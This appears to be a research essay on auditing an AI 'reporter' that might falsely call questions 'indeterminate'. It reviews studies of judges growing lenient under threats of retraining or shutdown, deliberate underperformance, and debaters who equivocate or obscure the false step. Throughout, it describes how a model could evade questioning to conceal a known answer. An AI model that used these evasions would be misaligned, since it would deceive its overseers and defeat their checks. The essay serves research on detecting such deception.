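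In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe, and varied one sentence about the consequences of the verdicts. In some versions, low scores might get the model that wrote the responses retrained or permanently shut down. The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest shift came on subtly harmful responses that a judge could excuse as informative, where one model's rate of "unsafe" verdicts fell from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent. That judge's answers varied somewhat at random, but another judge, run without random sampling, still shifted by 4 to 6 percentage points on the same material. A keyword search of the first judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

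In *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), by contrast, emotional stories barely affected how eight models decided loan applications, grade appeals and medical priorities under explicit rules. The rate of favourable decisions differed by only 0.1 percentage points between cases with an emotional story and cases with a neutral passage of similar length. The models were not simply ignoring their input, since they responded correctly 82 per cent of the time when a decisive fact changed, such as a credit score that rose above the required minimum. In a further test, where one case depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the story raised approvals by 8.2 points, but the margin of error included zero. An emotional story is also different from a threat to the model being judged. Still, both studies tentatively suggest that irrelevant pressure has most effect where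 the standard is vague, which is also where honest "indeterminate" labels belong.

To test the reporter for this, an auditor could use 400 pairs of similar diamonds belonging to the owner. For each pair, the auditor asks the same question about both stones, but tells the reporter that a "no" about one will stop a valuable plan and a "no" about the other will only be logged. The auditor tosses a coin to decide which stone gets the high stakes. The two instructions should be equally long and shouldn't hint at what happened to either stone.

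Because of the coin toss, the auditor doesn't need to know the true answers. Suppose that in 80 pairs the reporter labels one stone "indeterminate" and answers "no" about the other. If stakes made no difference, the "indeterminate" label would fall on the high-stakes stone in about 40 of those pairs. If it fell there in 60, chance would be a poor explanation, because a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Ordinary instability in the labels wouldn't explain the imbalance either, since it is equally likely to affect either stone.

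This would show that stakes affect the labels, but not that the reporter was concealing anything. Gupta and colleagues expected their judges to become stricter when high scores would release a model to millions of users, but they mostly became more lenient. A reporter might likewise tend to soften its answers whenever something important depends on them, whether or not that benefits it. The comparison would also fail to detect a reporter that falsely said "indeterminate" about every swapped stone, whatever the stakes. Even with a clear imbalance, the owner would not know which of the 60 high-stakes labels were false.

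## Do smaller questions and cross-examination pin the reporter down?

A question with no determinate answer can still depend on smaller questions that have determinate answers. If the reporter answers "indeterminate" when the owner asks about the diamond, she can drop the disputed word and ask whether anyone opened the vault, whether anything left it, and where the stone on the pedestal was last week. The answers may let her classify the case herself, without first choosing a sharpening or finding a safe paraphrase.

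### What happened to the chair

Christiano and colleagues restrict their project to narrow elicitation, but they work through a few borderline cases. In one, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects. An overseer asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched it, the AI should say yes, even if nothing in its own model corresponds to a single lasting chair. To her, the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

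If someone replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, "it has just been sitting there" is plainly false, whatever we call the result. An old ship with many new planks looks the same because its repairers chose parts like the old ones, not because it was left alone. Christiano and colleagues don't much mind what the AI calls the ship, as long as it can tell these two explanations apart.

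The auditor can ask about the diamond in the same way.

| Question | Untouched stone | Half the carbon gradually replaced | Fake swapped in overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | Yes | Indeterminate | No |
| Has any of the owner's carbon left the building? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone bring a whole stone into the vault after she left? | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the reporter labels the first question "indeterminate" but admits that someone carried the owner's stone out and another one in. Every admissible sharpening then gives "no", so the reporter's own account contradicts the label. To keep the label, the reporter would have to lie about the swap. In the earlier payoff example, the owner sometimes catches such a lie and penalises it heavily, whereas she excused the label.

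The reporter might call some of the smaller questions indeterminate too, and it could be right. If the thief brought in two halves and glued them together, it is unclear whether anyone brought in "a whole stone". The auditor can then ask about the halves. For physical events, a few rounds of questioning should lead to questions about which objects crossed the threshold and when. Questions that use words such as "healthy" may be harder to break down, because the smaller questions often contain vague words too.

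### Where the strawberry came from

Sometimes the auditor has to ask about earlier events. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It may be unclear whether the result is a strawberry, since people have never had to decide exactly which arrangements of atoms count as one, but it is much clearer whether it grew on a strawberry plant.

The AI might also have built the plant, with the right DNA, and then "strawberry plant" would be the unclear term. So the auditor asks where the plant came from. An ordinary plant grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to one that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Nobody disputes what that plant was. If the AI built the strawberry or the plant, the strawberry's origin can't be traced back this way.

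In the vault, the auditor would trace the stone on the pedestal back to the day the owner handed over her diamond, asking at each step where the stone was and what it was made from. An untouched stone would trace back to the owner, the fake to a workshop, and the half-replaced stone to both the owner and a laboratory.

The reporter doesn't have to explain a broken chain in detail. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance", even if the true explanation involved technology people couldn't understand, as long as the reporter didn't claim that the ordinary explanation held. This makes it harder for the reporter to evade the question by saying that the true explanation is too strange to put into human words.

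Tracing causes can help even when a concept is mistaken. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say there was miasma, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should say there was no miasma, although the pattern looks the same. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzier here, and wouldn't use such a case to show that a training method had failed.

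The method is less useful when a question concerns someone's present condition more than how it came about. Tracing why a woman is smiling could show whether she is content or acting, but wouldn't settle whether mild contentment counts as happiness. The method also needs an ordinary explanation to compare with the real one. If Bob picks 7 when asked for a random number, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reason even if tiny machines had influenced his neurons. But if he correctly names Paris as the capital of France because a machine in his head worked out the answer, it would be false to say that he got it right because he had learned it at school.

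### A row of stones

An auditor can also compare the disputed case with a series that runs from a clear "yes" to a clear "no". Imagine that in a single night someone replaces none of one diamond, a tenth of a second, and so on up to all of an eleventh, cutting away the old material and fusing new diamond in its place. The replacement has to be quick because one admissible sharpening allows any amount of gradual change, so a slow series would not end in a clear "no".

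The reporter should answer "yes" about the first stone and "no" about the last. In between, its labels can go from "yes" to "indeterminate" to "no", but they shouldn't go back, because any sharpening that makes the answer "yes" for one stone also makes it "yes" for a stone with less replaced. If the reporter labelled the nine middle stones at random, only 55 of the 19,683 possible sequences would follow this order, or about one in 360. Some wavering near the edges of the middle band is harmless, since it may be unclear where borderline cases begin. But a "no" for a stone with one fifth replaced and a "yes" for one with three fifths replaced would be inconsistent.

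Next, the auditor asks how much of the real stone someone replaced, and how quickly. If the reporter says "all of it, overnight", the stone belongs at the end of the series, where the reporter answered "no". The auditor should collect the labels for the invented stones before asking about the real one, because otherwise the reporter could extend its middle band to cover the disputed case.

A reporter that called all nine middle stones indeterminate would also pass the test of order. The auditor therefore needs people to label the same stones, to check whether the reporter's indeterminate band is suspiciously wide. Real cases can also differ in more than one respect. It isn't obvious whether replacing half a stone over ten years changes it more or less than replacing a fifth overnight, so the auditor can compare only cases where one is at least as altered as the other in every respect. No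 experiment has yet shown how well this proposed check works on a reporter.

### Debaters who called questions ambiguous

Research on *AI debate* has produced some evidence of how people evade questions when they argue for a wrong answer. AI debate is a proposed way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for different answers and look for faults in each other's case, and a person judges.

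In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the idea with human debaters and tricky physics puzzles. An honest debater defended the right answer, and a malicious one defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, even though they found the physics confusing.

The early debates were free-form, and they didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. When the honest debater asked an awkward question, the malicious one could claim that it was ambiguous and ask a different question to steer the debate away from the weak point. This probably worked because the judges didn't know enough physics to tell whether the question was ambiguous. The team described examples but didn't count how often the tactic succeeded.

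The team then made debaters set out separate claims and pursue one at a time. This made it harder to change the subject, but malicious debaters could still change what their words meant. For example, a debater argues that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater claims that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If challenged, the debater defends the first claim by listing 2, 3 and 5, and the second by listing 5 and 7. Both claims are true if "between" includes the endpoints, but adding them counts 5 twice.

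A reporter could defend a false "indeterminate" about the fake diamond in much the same way. It might claim that the stone on the pedestal "continues" the owner's diamond, and that in one reasonable sense a stone that continues her diamond is her diamond. If the auditor challenges the first claim, the reporter can say "continues" means that the stone is in the same place and looks the same. If the auditor challenges the second, it can say the word means that the stone came from hers by gradual change, although neither meaning makes both claims true.

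### Questioning an earlier copy

The OpenAI team's remedy was *cross-examination*. A copy of each debater is saved when it makes a claim, and the opponent can later ask this copy what the claim meant. The copy has a record of what the debater said, but no information about which part the opponent plans to attack.

In the primes example, the copy might say that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5 and includes 10. That range contains only one prime, 7, so the claim that it contains two is false. If the copy instead includes 5 in both ranges, the opponent can point out that the total counts 5 twice. A copy of the reporter would likewise have to say what "continues" meant before it knew which of its claims the auditor would challenge.

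The malicious debater could choose a meaning at random each time, but the opponent can question several copies of the debater. If each copy is equally likely to give either of two meanings, the chance that ten copies all give the same meaning is 1 in 512. If the answers conflict, the opponent can show them to the judge.

The team believed that cross-examination helped in practice, but it couldn't copy people, as one can easily copy a model. Instead, it had debaters replay part of a debate when an answer about meaning came as a surprise, which relied on their good faith. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) report in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that, in theory, debate with cross-examination can settle any problem in the class NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are far too long for a judge to read. This result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited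 computing power.

Honest copies can disagree too, especially about abstruse questions. Suppose each copy has a 5 per cent chance of giving an unusual answer. If the auditor questions ten copies and treats any disagreement as dishonesty, an honest reporter will fail about 40 per cent of the time. If the auditor allows up to two dissenting answers, an honest reporter will fail only about 1 per cent of the time, while a reporter that chooses between two meanings at random will still fail 89 per cent of the time. The auditor would need to measure how often honest copies disagree on harmless questions.

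The reporter could also refuse to choose a meaning. In a physics debate, a debater who won't say whether a claim is true can't then use that claim to support an answer. That restriction matters less to a reporter defending "indeterminate", because its position is already that the question has no determinate answer. So the auditor should first require the reporter to make positive claims, including which sharpening gives "yes" and which gives "no", and then cross-examine it about them.

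When a puzzle's wording was unclear, the OpenAI team let debaters consult a *question-definer*, a person who saw their questions about the wording but not the debate. The vault's owner could do this job. She could say what she meant by "the diamond" without knowing which answer her reply would favour, although she may never have considered a half-replaced stone.

### A false step that neither side can find

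Splitting up an argument helps only if someone can find the false part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones. Both sides may know that one of the answers is wrong, but neither can work out which.

A dishonest debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that no range contains one. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. To identify a range where the debater is wrong, the opponent would have to factor the number, which is so hard that some encryption relies on the difficulty. The same problem arose in the OpenAI team's human debates. As far as the team could tell, debaters could construct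 such arguments for every physics puzzle it was studying.

Something similar could happen in the vault if the predictor infers from the stone's weight that it is a fake but never works out when the thief swapped it. The reporter could deny the swap by claiming, for each of the roughly 10,000 minutes in a week, that nobody exchanged the stone during that minute. One of these claims is false, but an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, so the argument would usually look the same to the auditor as an honest one about an untouched stone. A second copy of the reporter couldn't help, because it would have no more information about the timing.

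Vague words can produce an argument in which no step is plainly false at all. Suppose a reporter argues as follows:

1. A stone that someone half replaced overnight is still the owner's diamond.
2. If that stone is her diamond, then so is the fake.

Together, these claims imply that the fake is her diamond, which is false. But the first claim is borderline, because some admissible sharpenings accept the half-replaced stone and others don't. The second is borderline too, because it is false on the sharpenings that accept the stone and true on the rest. A judge who looks only for a plainly false step won't find one, however capable the opponent is. The remedy is to make the reporter choose a sharpening, which makes exactly one of its claims false. Cross-examination can ensure that it uses the same sharpening for both.

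### Probabilities for the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* so that an honest opponent no longer has to find the false part. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. The prover then says whether the estimator's probability for the original claim was too high or too low, and chooses one of the smaller claims to examine next. They repeat this until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, apart from an initial reward for agreeing with the estimator's first estimate.

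Suppose the prover divides the week into ten periods and claims that nobody swapped the stone in any of them. The estimator knows that a swap happened but not when, so it gives each period a 0.9 probability of having no swap, and still says that the ten claims can't all be true. The prover doesn't know when the swap happened either, so it can't find a probability that is reliably too high or too low, and it earns almost nothing from the obfuscated argument.

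Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument, meaning one in which small errors in the parts have a limited effect on the conclusion. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if the following holds:

if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

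The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. (An earlier preprint defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that a later version corrected.)

Suppose, for example, that a claim depends on whether most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If the errors fall at random among the supporting studies, each has a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

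The claim that nobody swapped the stone in any of ten periods is less stable. A single error overturns it, and if that error is equally likely to be in any period, each part has only a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. So ρ is 10, and if the claim were divided into 10,000 minutes instead, ρ would be 10,000. An honest reporter would do better to cite many independent signs that the stone is the original, such as its weight and internal flaws. Buhl and colleagues point out that an unstable argument leads to no answer rather than a false one, but that the method isn't very useful if this happens often.

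A newer protocol, proposed by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, puts the stability requirement into the rules. The second debater either shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first debater loses, or chooses one part to challenge. If the argument isn't too sensitive, a suitable random choice finds a false part with probability at least 1/ρ in each round. With ρ at 4 and four rounds, a single debate catches a dishonest debater with probability at least 1/256. By comparison, if each round had 99 claims, checking everything would mean examining about 96 million. Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier guarantee holds only on average.

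### When the parts are vague

Both protocols assume that every smaller claim has a yes-or-no answer and that a human judge could answer the lowest-level ones. A judge can be made to answer yes or no about a half-replaced stone, but the result would then depend on a ruling that could reasonably have gone the other way. Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. both defend the stability requirement partly because human judgements are fuzzy, and an argument shouldn't depend on getting each one exactly right.

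However, stability protects only against small errors. If either answer to a borderline claim is defensible, two reasonable judges might disagree half the time. With ρ at 4, the upper limit on how often the conclusion changes reaches 100 per cent once each part has a one in four chance of being wrong, so stability offers no protection here.

Adding more evidence may not help if it all depends on the same vague word. An earlier method is meant to make arguments stable by taking a majority of independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post whose author says no specialist has checked it, argues that this method can fail when the evidence is correlated. If sixty claims all rely on one borderline sense of "the same stone", a judge who rejects that sense could reverse all sixty.

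The argument for the label "indeterminate" is fairly stable, because the reporter needs to establish only four claims: one sharpening gives "yes", another gives "no", the first is admissible, and the second is admissible. An error in any one of them would defeat the argument, so ρ is 4. For the fake diamond, at least one of the four must be false. The first two concern what happened to the stone, and the auditor can use smaller questions to make them as precise as he or she likes.

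Smaller questions are less useful for deciding whether a sharpening is admissible, because that depends partly on the owner's purposes. Buhl and colleagues limit their proposal to questions about AI research and exclude those that involve value judgements. An auditor of indeterminacy labels can't exclude value judgements, because they help determine which labels are true.

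## Can forced choices and internal representations reveal a hidden answer?

An auditor can also require the reporter to answer "yes" or "no" about a stone it called indeterminate. Its choices may show that it had an answer all along. If they don't, the auditor can look for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Both methods need some cases in which the auditor knows what happened in the vault.

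### Scoring worse than a guess

Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss can use a *symptom validity test*. They might show the patient 100 pictures, then pair each one with a new picture and ask which of the two the patient saw before. Someone who remembers nothing has to guess, and will get about 50 right. Guessing produces a score of 35 or lower in fewer than one in 500 tests, so a patient who does that badly has almost certainly recognised many of the pictures and deliberately chosen the new ones instead.

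In the clinic, scores below chance are rare, so the test misses many fakers and clinicians combine several tests. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the same idea on three small language models from 2024, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, using exam questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so a guesser would get 10 per cent right. Cacioli instructed the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. The score did not fall significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest was 15.6 per cent.

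Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, and depending on the subject, 61 to 89 per cent of their answers stayed the same. Llama obeyed, but it did so by favouring two positions in the list. Options E and F received 58 per cent of its answers, up from about 21 per cent. On physics questions where E happened to be correct, Llama's accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was supposed to be failing. (Cacioli kept the options in their original order, so a quirk in how the exam arranged its wrong answers may have contributed.)

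When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer instead, Qwen's score on economics fell to 2.4 per cent and Phi's to 3.0. So these two models could identify right answers and avoid them, but a general request to underperform didn't make them do it. A reporter whose training had penalised "no" would have a much more specific answer to avoid, and its scores might fall below chance, unlike those of the models given the general request. Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect with other methods too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers could not reliably distinguish models trained to underperform from harmless ones.

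### Planting stones with known answers

The clinical test works because the psychologist knows which picture is the right one. The question about the half-replaced diamond has no right answer, so responses to it can't be scored or compared with chance. An honest reporter that can't say "indeterminate" might fall back on one sharpening and answer "yes" 20 times out of 20, so that result would not show that it had been hiding a "yes".

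The auditor can solve this problem by mixing in cases with known answers. Suppose the auditor secretly swaps 100 stones for fakes and leaves another 100 alone. The footage looks the same for all of them, but the predictor has sensor readings that distinguish them. The reporter then calls 60 of the 200 stones indeterminate. All 60 labels are false. If the reporter didn't know which stones were fakes, about 30 of the labels should be on fakes. Chance would put 45 or more there less than once in 5,000 tries, so if that happens, the reporter almost certainly used information about the swaps when it said that the question had no answer.

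If the labels fall evenly, the auditor can force a "yes" or "no" about the same 60 stones. Counting right answers is risky here, as Llama's habit illustrates. A reporter that always answered "yes" would get every fake wrong, so if most of the labelled stones were fakes, it would score far below chance even with no information about the swaps. The auditor should instead compare how often the reporter answers "yes" about fakes and about untouched stones. If the reporter has no information about the swaps, the two rates should be about equal, whatever its habits.

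Equal rates don't prove ignorance. The reporter could be answering at random on purpose, or it could have information that this question format doesn't reveal. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on the biographies of invented people. The models correctly answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about these people, such as what someone's favourite food was, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The auditor should therefore also ask an open question, such as what happened to the stone.

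Unequal rates don't prove concealment either. A reporter that honestly accepts too many sharpenings might call every fake indeterminate and every untouched stone a plain "yes". Planted cases also show only how the reporter treats incidents that an auditor can stage.

### Looking for truth in the activations

A probe uses a model's internal activity instead of its stated answer. As the model reads a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. One simple way to get the weights is to take the difference between the average activations for many true statements and those for many false ones.

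Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that probes made this way generalised as well as more elaborate ones, and that changing activations along such a direction could make a model treat false statements as true. They trained the probes on simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". That was sensible for a study of truth, but it means the probes were never trained on borderline cases. Such a probe will still give a borderline sentence a total on one side of the threshold or the other.

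Some training methods actively push borderline cases towards an answer. *Contrast-consistent search*, which Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) describe in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, needs no labels. It takes pairs of opposite statements, such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault", and assigns them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

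(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises that. For the half-replaced stone, neither statement deserves more credence than the other. But giving both 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.25, and giving both 0, on the grounds that neither is true, incurs a penalty of 1. A flat "yes" or "no" incurs no penalty. If this probe found a confident "yes" inside a reporter whose answer was "indeterminate", the "yes" might come from the probe's own training.

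Working without labels has other difficulties. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for tasks that people can't supervise, including some that use no labels and some that train on easy cases in the hope of handling hard ones. None performed reliably on all three problems in the study.

### A third class for missing knowledge

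A probe with a third class looks more promising for the auditor. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes to sort statements into "true", "false" and "neither". They tested 16 openly available models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on about 22,700 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

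The probe has three parts, which test separately for signs that a statement is true, false or neither. A final step turns their scores into three probabilities. The probe covers every word because the evidence may appear before the end of the sentence. A further step, called conformal prediction, can return a set of more than one class when the probabilities don't clearly favor one. This set should contain the right class at a rate chosen in advance, as long as new statements resemble those used to calibrate the conformal step.

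Probes trained only on "true" and "false" often put "neither" statements confidently into one of those classes, even when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a step that allowed for uncertainty. The three-part probe did better, and it carried over best from one subject to another. Its directions for "true" and "false" scored 1.93 on a measure that equals 1 when two directions lie on a single line and 2 when they are fully independent, so they were nearly independent rather than simple opposites. Asking the models a multiple-choice question about each statement was less reliable than probing, because they tended to favour one class, and one Qwen model answered "false" far too often.

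However, "neither" here means that the model's knowledge gives too little support to the statement and too little to its negation:

P(statement) < ζ and P(negation) < ξ,

where ζ and ξ are thresholds. A reporter that thinks it equally likely that a thief swapped the diamond and that nobody touched it would put "the diamond is in the vault" in this class. That is ignorance. The half-replaced stone might end up there too, since the facts favour neither answer, so the class would not tell the owner whether to buy another sensor.

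The test statements are narrower than the definition. All 6,252 of the "neither" statements concern invented things, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose them because a model could not have learned anything about them, and they say that someone still needs to check whether such statements capture how models represent ambiguous facts. The probe may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names. If so, its results would be weak evidence about the owner's diamond, because the predictor has followed every atom of it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that changing the activations along the "true" direction affected the models' outputs, but they did not test this for "neither".

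### Ambiguous sentences inside and out

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, looked for ambiguity itself. They started with 40 ambiguous sentences, such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope, and swapped words to make 1,529 sentences in all. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings plausible, but replacing it with "dress" leaves only the reading in which the woman has the dress, because a dress wouldn't help the man see her.

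Four models of about 7 billion parameters did badly when asked which sentences were ambiguous. On the 1,097 sentences with an ambiguous structure, their average accuracy ranged from 36 to 53 per cent. About half of the sentences were ambiguous, so random guessing would have done about as well as the best model, Gemma, which scored 53 per cent by answering "yes" to nearly everything. Linear probes on the models' activations reached 90 per cent or more.

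The two results come from different tests, although together they suggest that a model has information it doesn't report. The probes were used on only 142 versions of the telescope sentence. The answer for each version depends largely on the last noun, and the probes applied to that noun or the full stop after it performed best. A probe could therefore do well by learning which nouns name things people look through, without detecting ambiguity. Karamolegkou and colleagues also suspect that the models had memorised some of the original sentences.

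Mistral's 36 per cent is far below chance on a two-way question. Mistral probably just misapplied the idea of ambiguity, since it had no evident reason to hide which sentences were ambiguous, but a psychologist might take such a score as a sign of faking. A low score from a reporter would need the same caution before being treated as evidence of faking.

### Whose judgement does the probe learn?

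An auditor needs labelled examples to train a probe for indeterminacy. If people label incidents after watching the footage, they will use "indeterminate" for the ones that puzzle them. The probe may then learn to detect whether a human would be puzzled, which is what a human simulator would report anyway.

Suppose people label 1,000 incidents and are puzzled by 100. The question really is indeterminate in 90 of these, but in the other 10 people were confused by an odd reflection. They also label 10 other indeterminate incidents "yes" because the carbon was replaced invisibly. A probe that detected puzzlement would match all 1,000 labels, while one that detected indeterminacy would disagree with 20 of them, so training would favour the puzzlement probe.

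The auditor could show people a complete description of each incident instead of the footage. This would prevent mistakes about what happened, but people can still be puzzled by a question that has an answer, such as where a snake's tail begins. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe a related mismatch in ordinary truth probes. A researcher labels "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false after checking a map, but the model may never have learned anything about Bissau. The probe then learns the researcher's labels, which may not match what the model represents.

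Avoiding the disputed word would be safer. The auditor could train one probe to detect whether at least nine tenths of the owner's carbon is in the vault, and another to detect whether her stone has been there throughout, changing only gradually. The auditor knows the answers to both in staged incidents. The auditor can then read the two results like a reporter's answers under the two sharpenings, although the activations can't show whether either sharpening is admissible.

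### When a probe and an answer disagree

If both probes indicate that the stone is a fake and the reporter still says "indeterminate", research on truth probes gives the auditor reasons to be cautious about treating this as proof of a lie.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with the answers of two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate on average. On one set of true and false claims, GPT-J's own answers were right 50 per cent of the time and its probe was right 71 per cent of the time. In most disagreements, however, either the probe or the answer was uncertain. Only the set of true and false claims had many cases in which the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, and the probes also made many errors on that set.

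Some of the probes' advantage came from training on many labelled examples, which the models had not received. After similar training, GPT-2 XL's own answers beat the probe's on two of the three sets. Liu, Casper and colleagues add that a confident conflict is necessary for a model to believe one thing and say another, but isn't enough to show it. For the auditor, a probe that puts the chance of a swap at 60 per cent is weak evidence against any label. Even if the probe puts it at 99 per cent, the predictor may represent a swap that the reporter never learned to read.

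A probe's result can also depend on irrelevant text nearby. Schouten and colleagues measured how much a probe's probability for a statement changed when a supporting or contradicting sentence came before it. They then replaced that sentence with an unrelated one or with random characters. For one probe of Llama2-7b, trained on statements without context, the unrelated sentence had 0.90 times the effect of the relevant one on school science questions, and the random characters had 1.04 times the effect. Training with relevant sentences included reduced these figures to 0.58 and 0.52, which are still large given that irrelevant text should have no effect.

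They also compared two versions of a model called OLMo and found that, in its later layers, the version trained to follow instructions was more likely to treat earlier sentences as true. If a reporter writes "this question has no determinate answer" and the auditor reads the activations afterwards, the probe may partly be detecting the effect of that sentence. The auditor should collect the activations before the reporter gives its label, and should measure how much the probe's output shifts after harmless changes to the surrounding text.

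### Models that read activations

A probe can be used only for the question it was trained on. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. The auditor runs the reporter on a prompt, copies its activations, and adds them at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, which also contains a question such as "Did anyone bring a stone into the vault?" The oracle answers without seeing the reporter's text.

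Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples, made up of questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after a given point. The oracles could then handle tasks unlike those they were trained on. In one, 20 models each had a secret word that they gave hints about but never said. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals.

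But Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, and they often answered even when their confidence was low. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that some oracles answered "No" to yes-or-no questions by default. On a test for flattery, one oracle's answers were right only half the time, no better than chance. Yet it favoured "Yes" over "No" more strongly in a case where the correct answer was "Yes" than in one where it was "No" 83 per cent of the time. An auditor who asked whether the diamond was in the vault and heard "No" could easily mistake the oracle's default for a hidden answer. The auditor would need to compare how strongly the oracle favours "No" for this diamond with how strongly it does so for stones whose history is known.

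*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made things up when testers pressed for detail. Oracles also sometimes reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which is another reason to collect activations before the reporter gives its label. Bauer and colleagues' benchmark scores the oracle's answers for vagueness, but it doesn't test questions that are themselves vague.

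Repeating a question helps filter out invented answers. Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time on the secret-word task. It was right 94.3 per cent of the time when at least eight of its ten answers agreed, but only about a fifth of cases met that standard. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the same kind of task. Scoring each answer on a list prepared in advance worked best, and asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal.

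These methods assume that one answer is right. Ten oracles that answer "no" about a half-replaced stone may only share a bias toward the stricter sharpening. Agreement can also hide a fault in the oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that could no longer name certain concepts after further training, although the concepts were still present in the activations. According to a forum post on the same experiments, the failing oracles were usually confident.

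*Telling FIBS* (October 2026) comes closest to the auditor's problem. It gives an activation oracle a forced-choice question about activations from models that deny having a hidden goal. The experimenters gave those models their goals, so the oracle's answers can be checked against the right ones. There seems to be no published test of an activation oracle on borderline cases, or on questions where the right reply is that nothing would settle the matter.

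### An experiment with three kinds of incident

An experiment on a simulated vault could fill this gap. The experimenters would write 1,200 incidents and train a predictor on sensor logs and descriptions of the footage. The reporter would answer the question "Has someone taken the owner's diamond?", so that the unwelcome answer is "yes". There would be 400 incidents of each kind:

- **Hidden yes.** The log records that a thief swapped the stone for a fake.
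- **Ignorance.** The sensors were off. In half of these incidents a thief swapped the stone, and in the other half nobody touched it.
- **Indeterminacy.** The log records that someone gradually replaced half the carbon.

The footage would look odd in half the incidents of each kind and ordinary in the other half. A method that detected only human puzzlement could not then distinguish the three kinds.

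The experimenters would train one reporter to answer honestly. They would train another to say "indeterminate" in all three situations, by rewarding that label whenever the true answer was "yes" and by treating it as equivalent to "I don't know". Using a separate set of incidents, they would train two probes on the precise facts about carbon and gradual change. No one would train a probe on the word "indeterminate". If the methods work, the second reporter should produce this pattern:

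| Incident | Probe: nine tenths of the carbon present? | Probe: same stone, changed only gradually? | Forced yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden yes | Confident no | Confident no | May show that it can distinguish swapped from untouched stones |
| Ignorance | Unsure | Unsure | "Yes" equally often for swapped and untouched stones |
| Indeterminacy | Confident no | Confident yes | No right answer to score |

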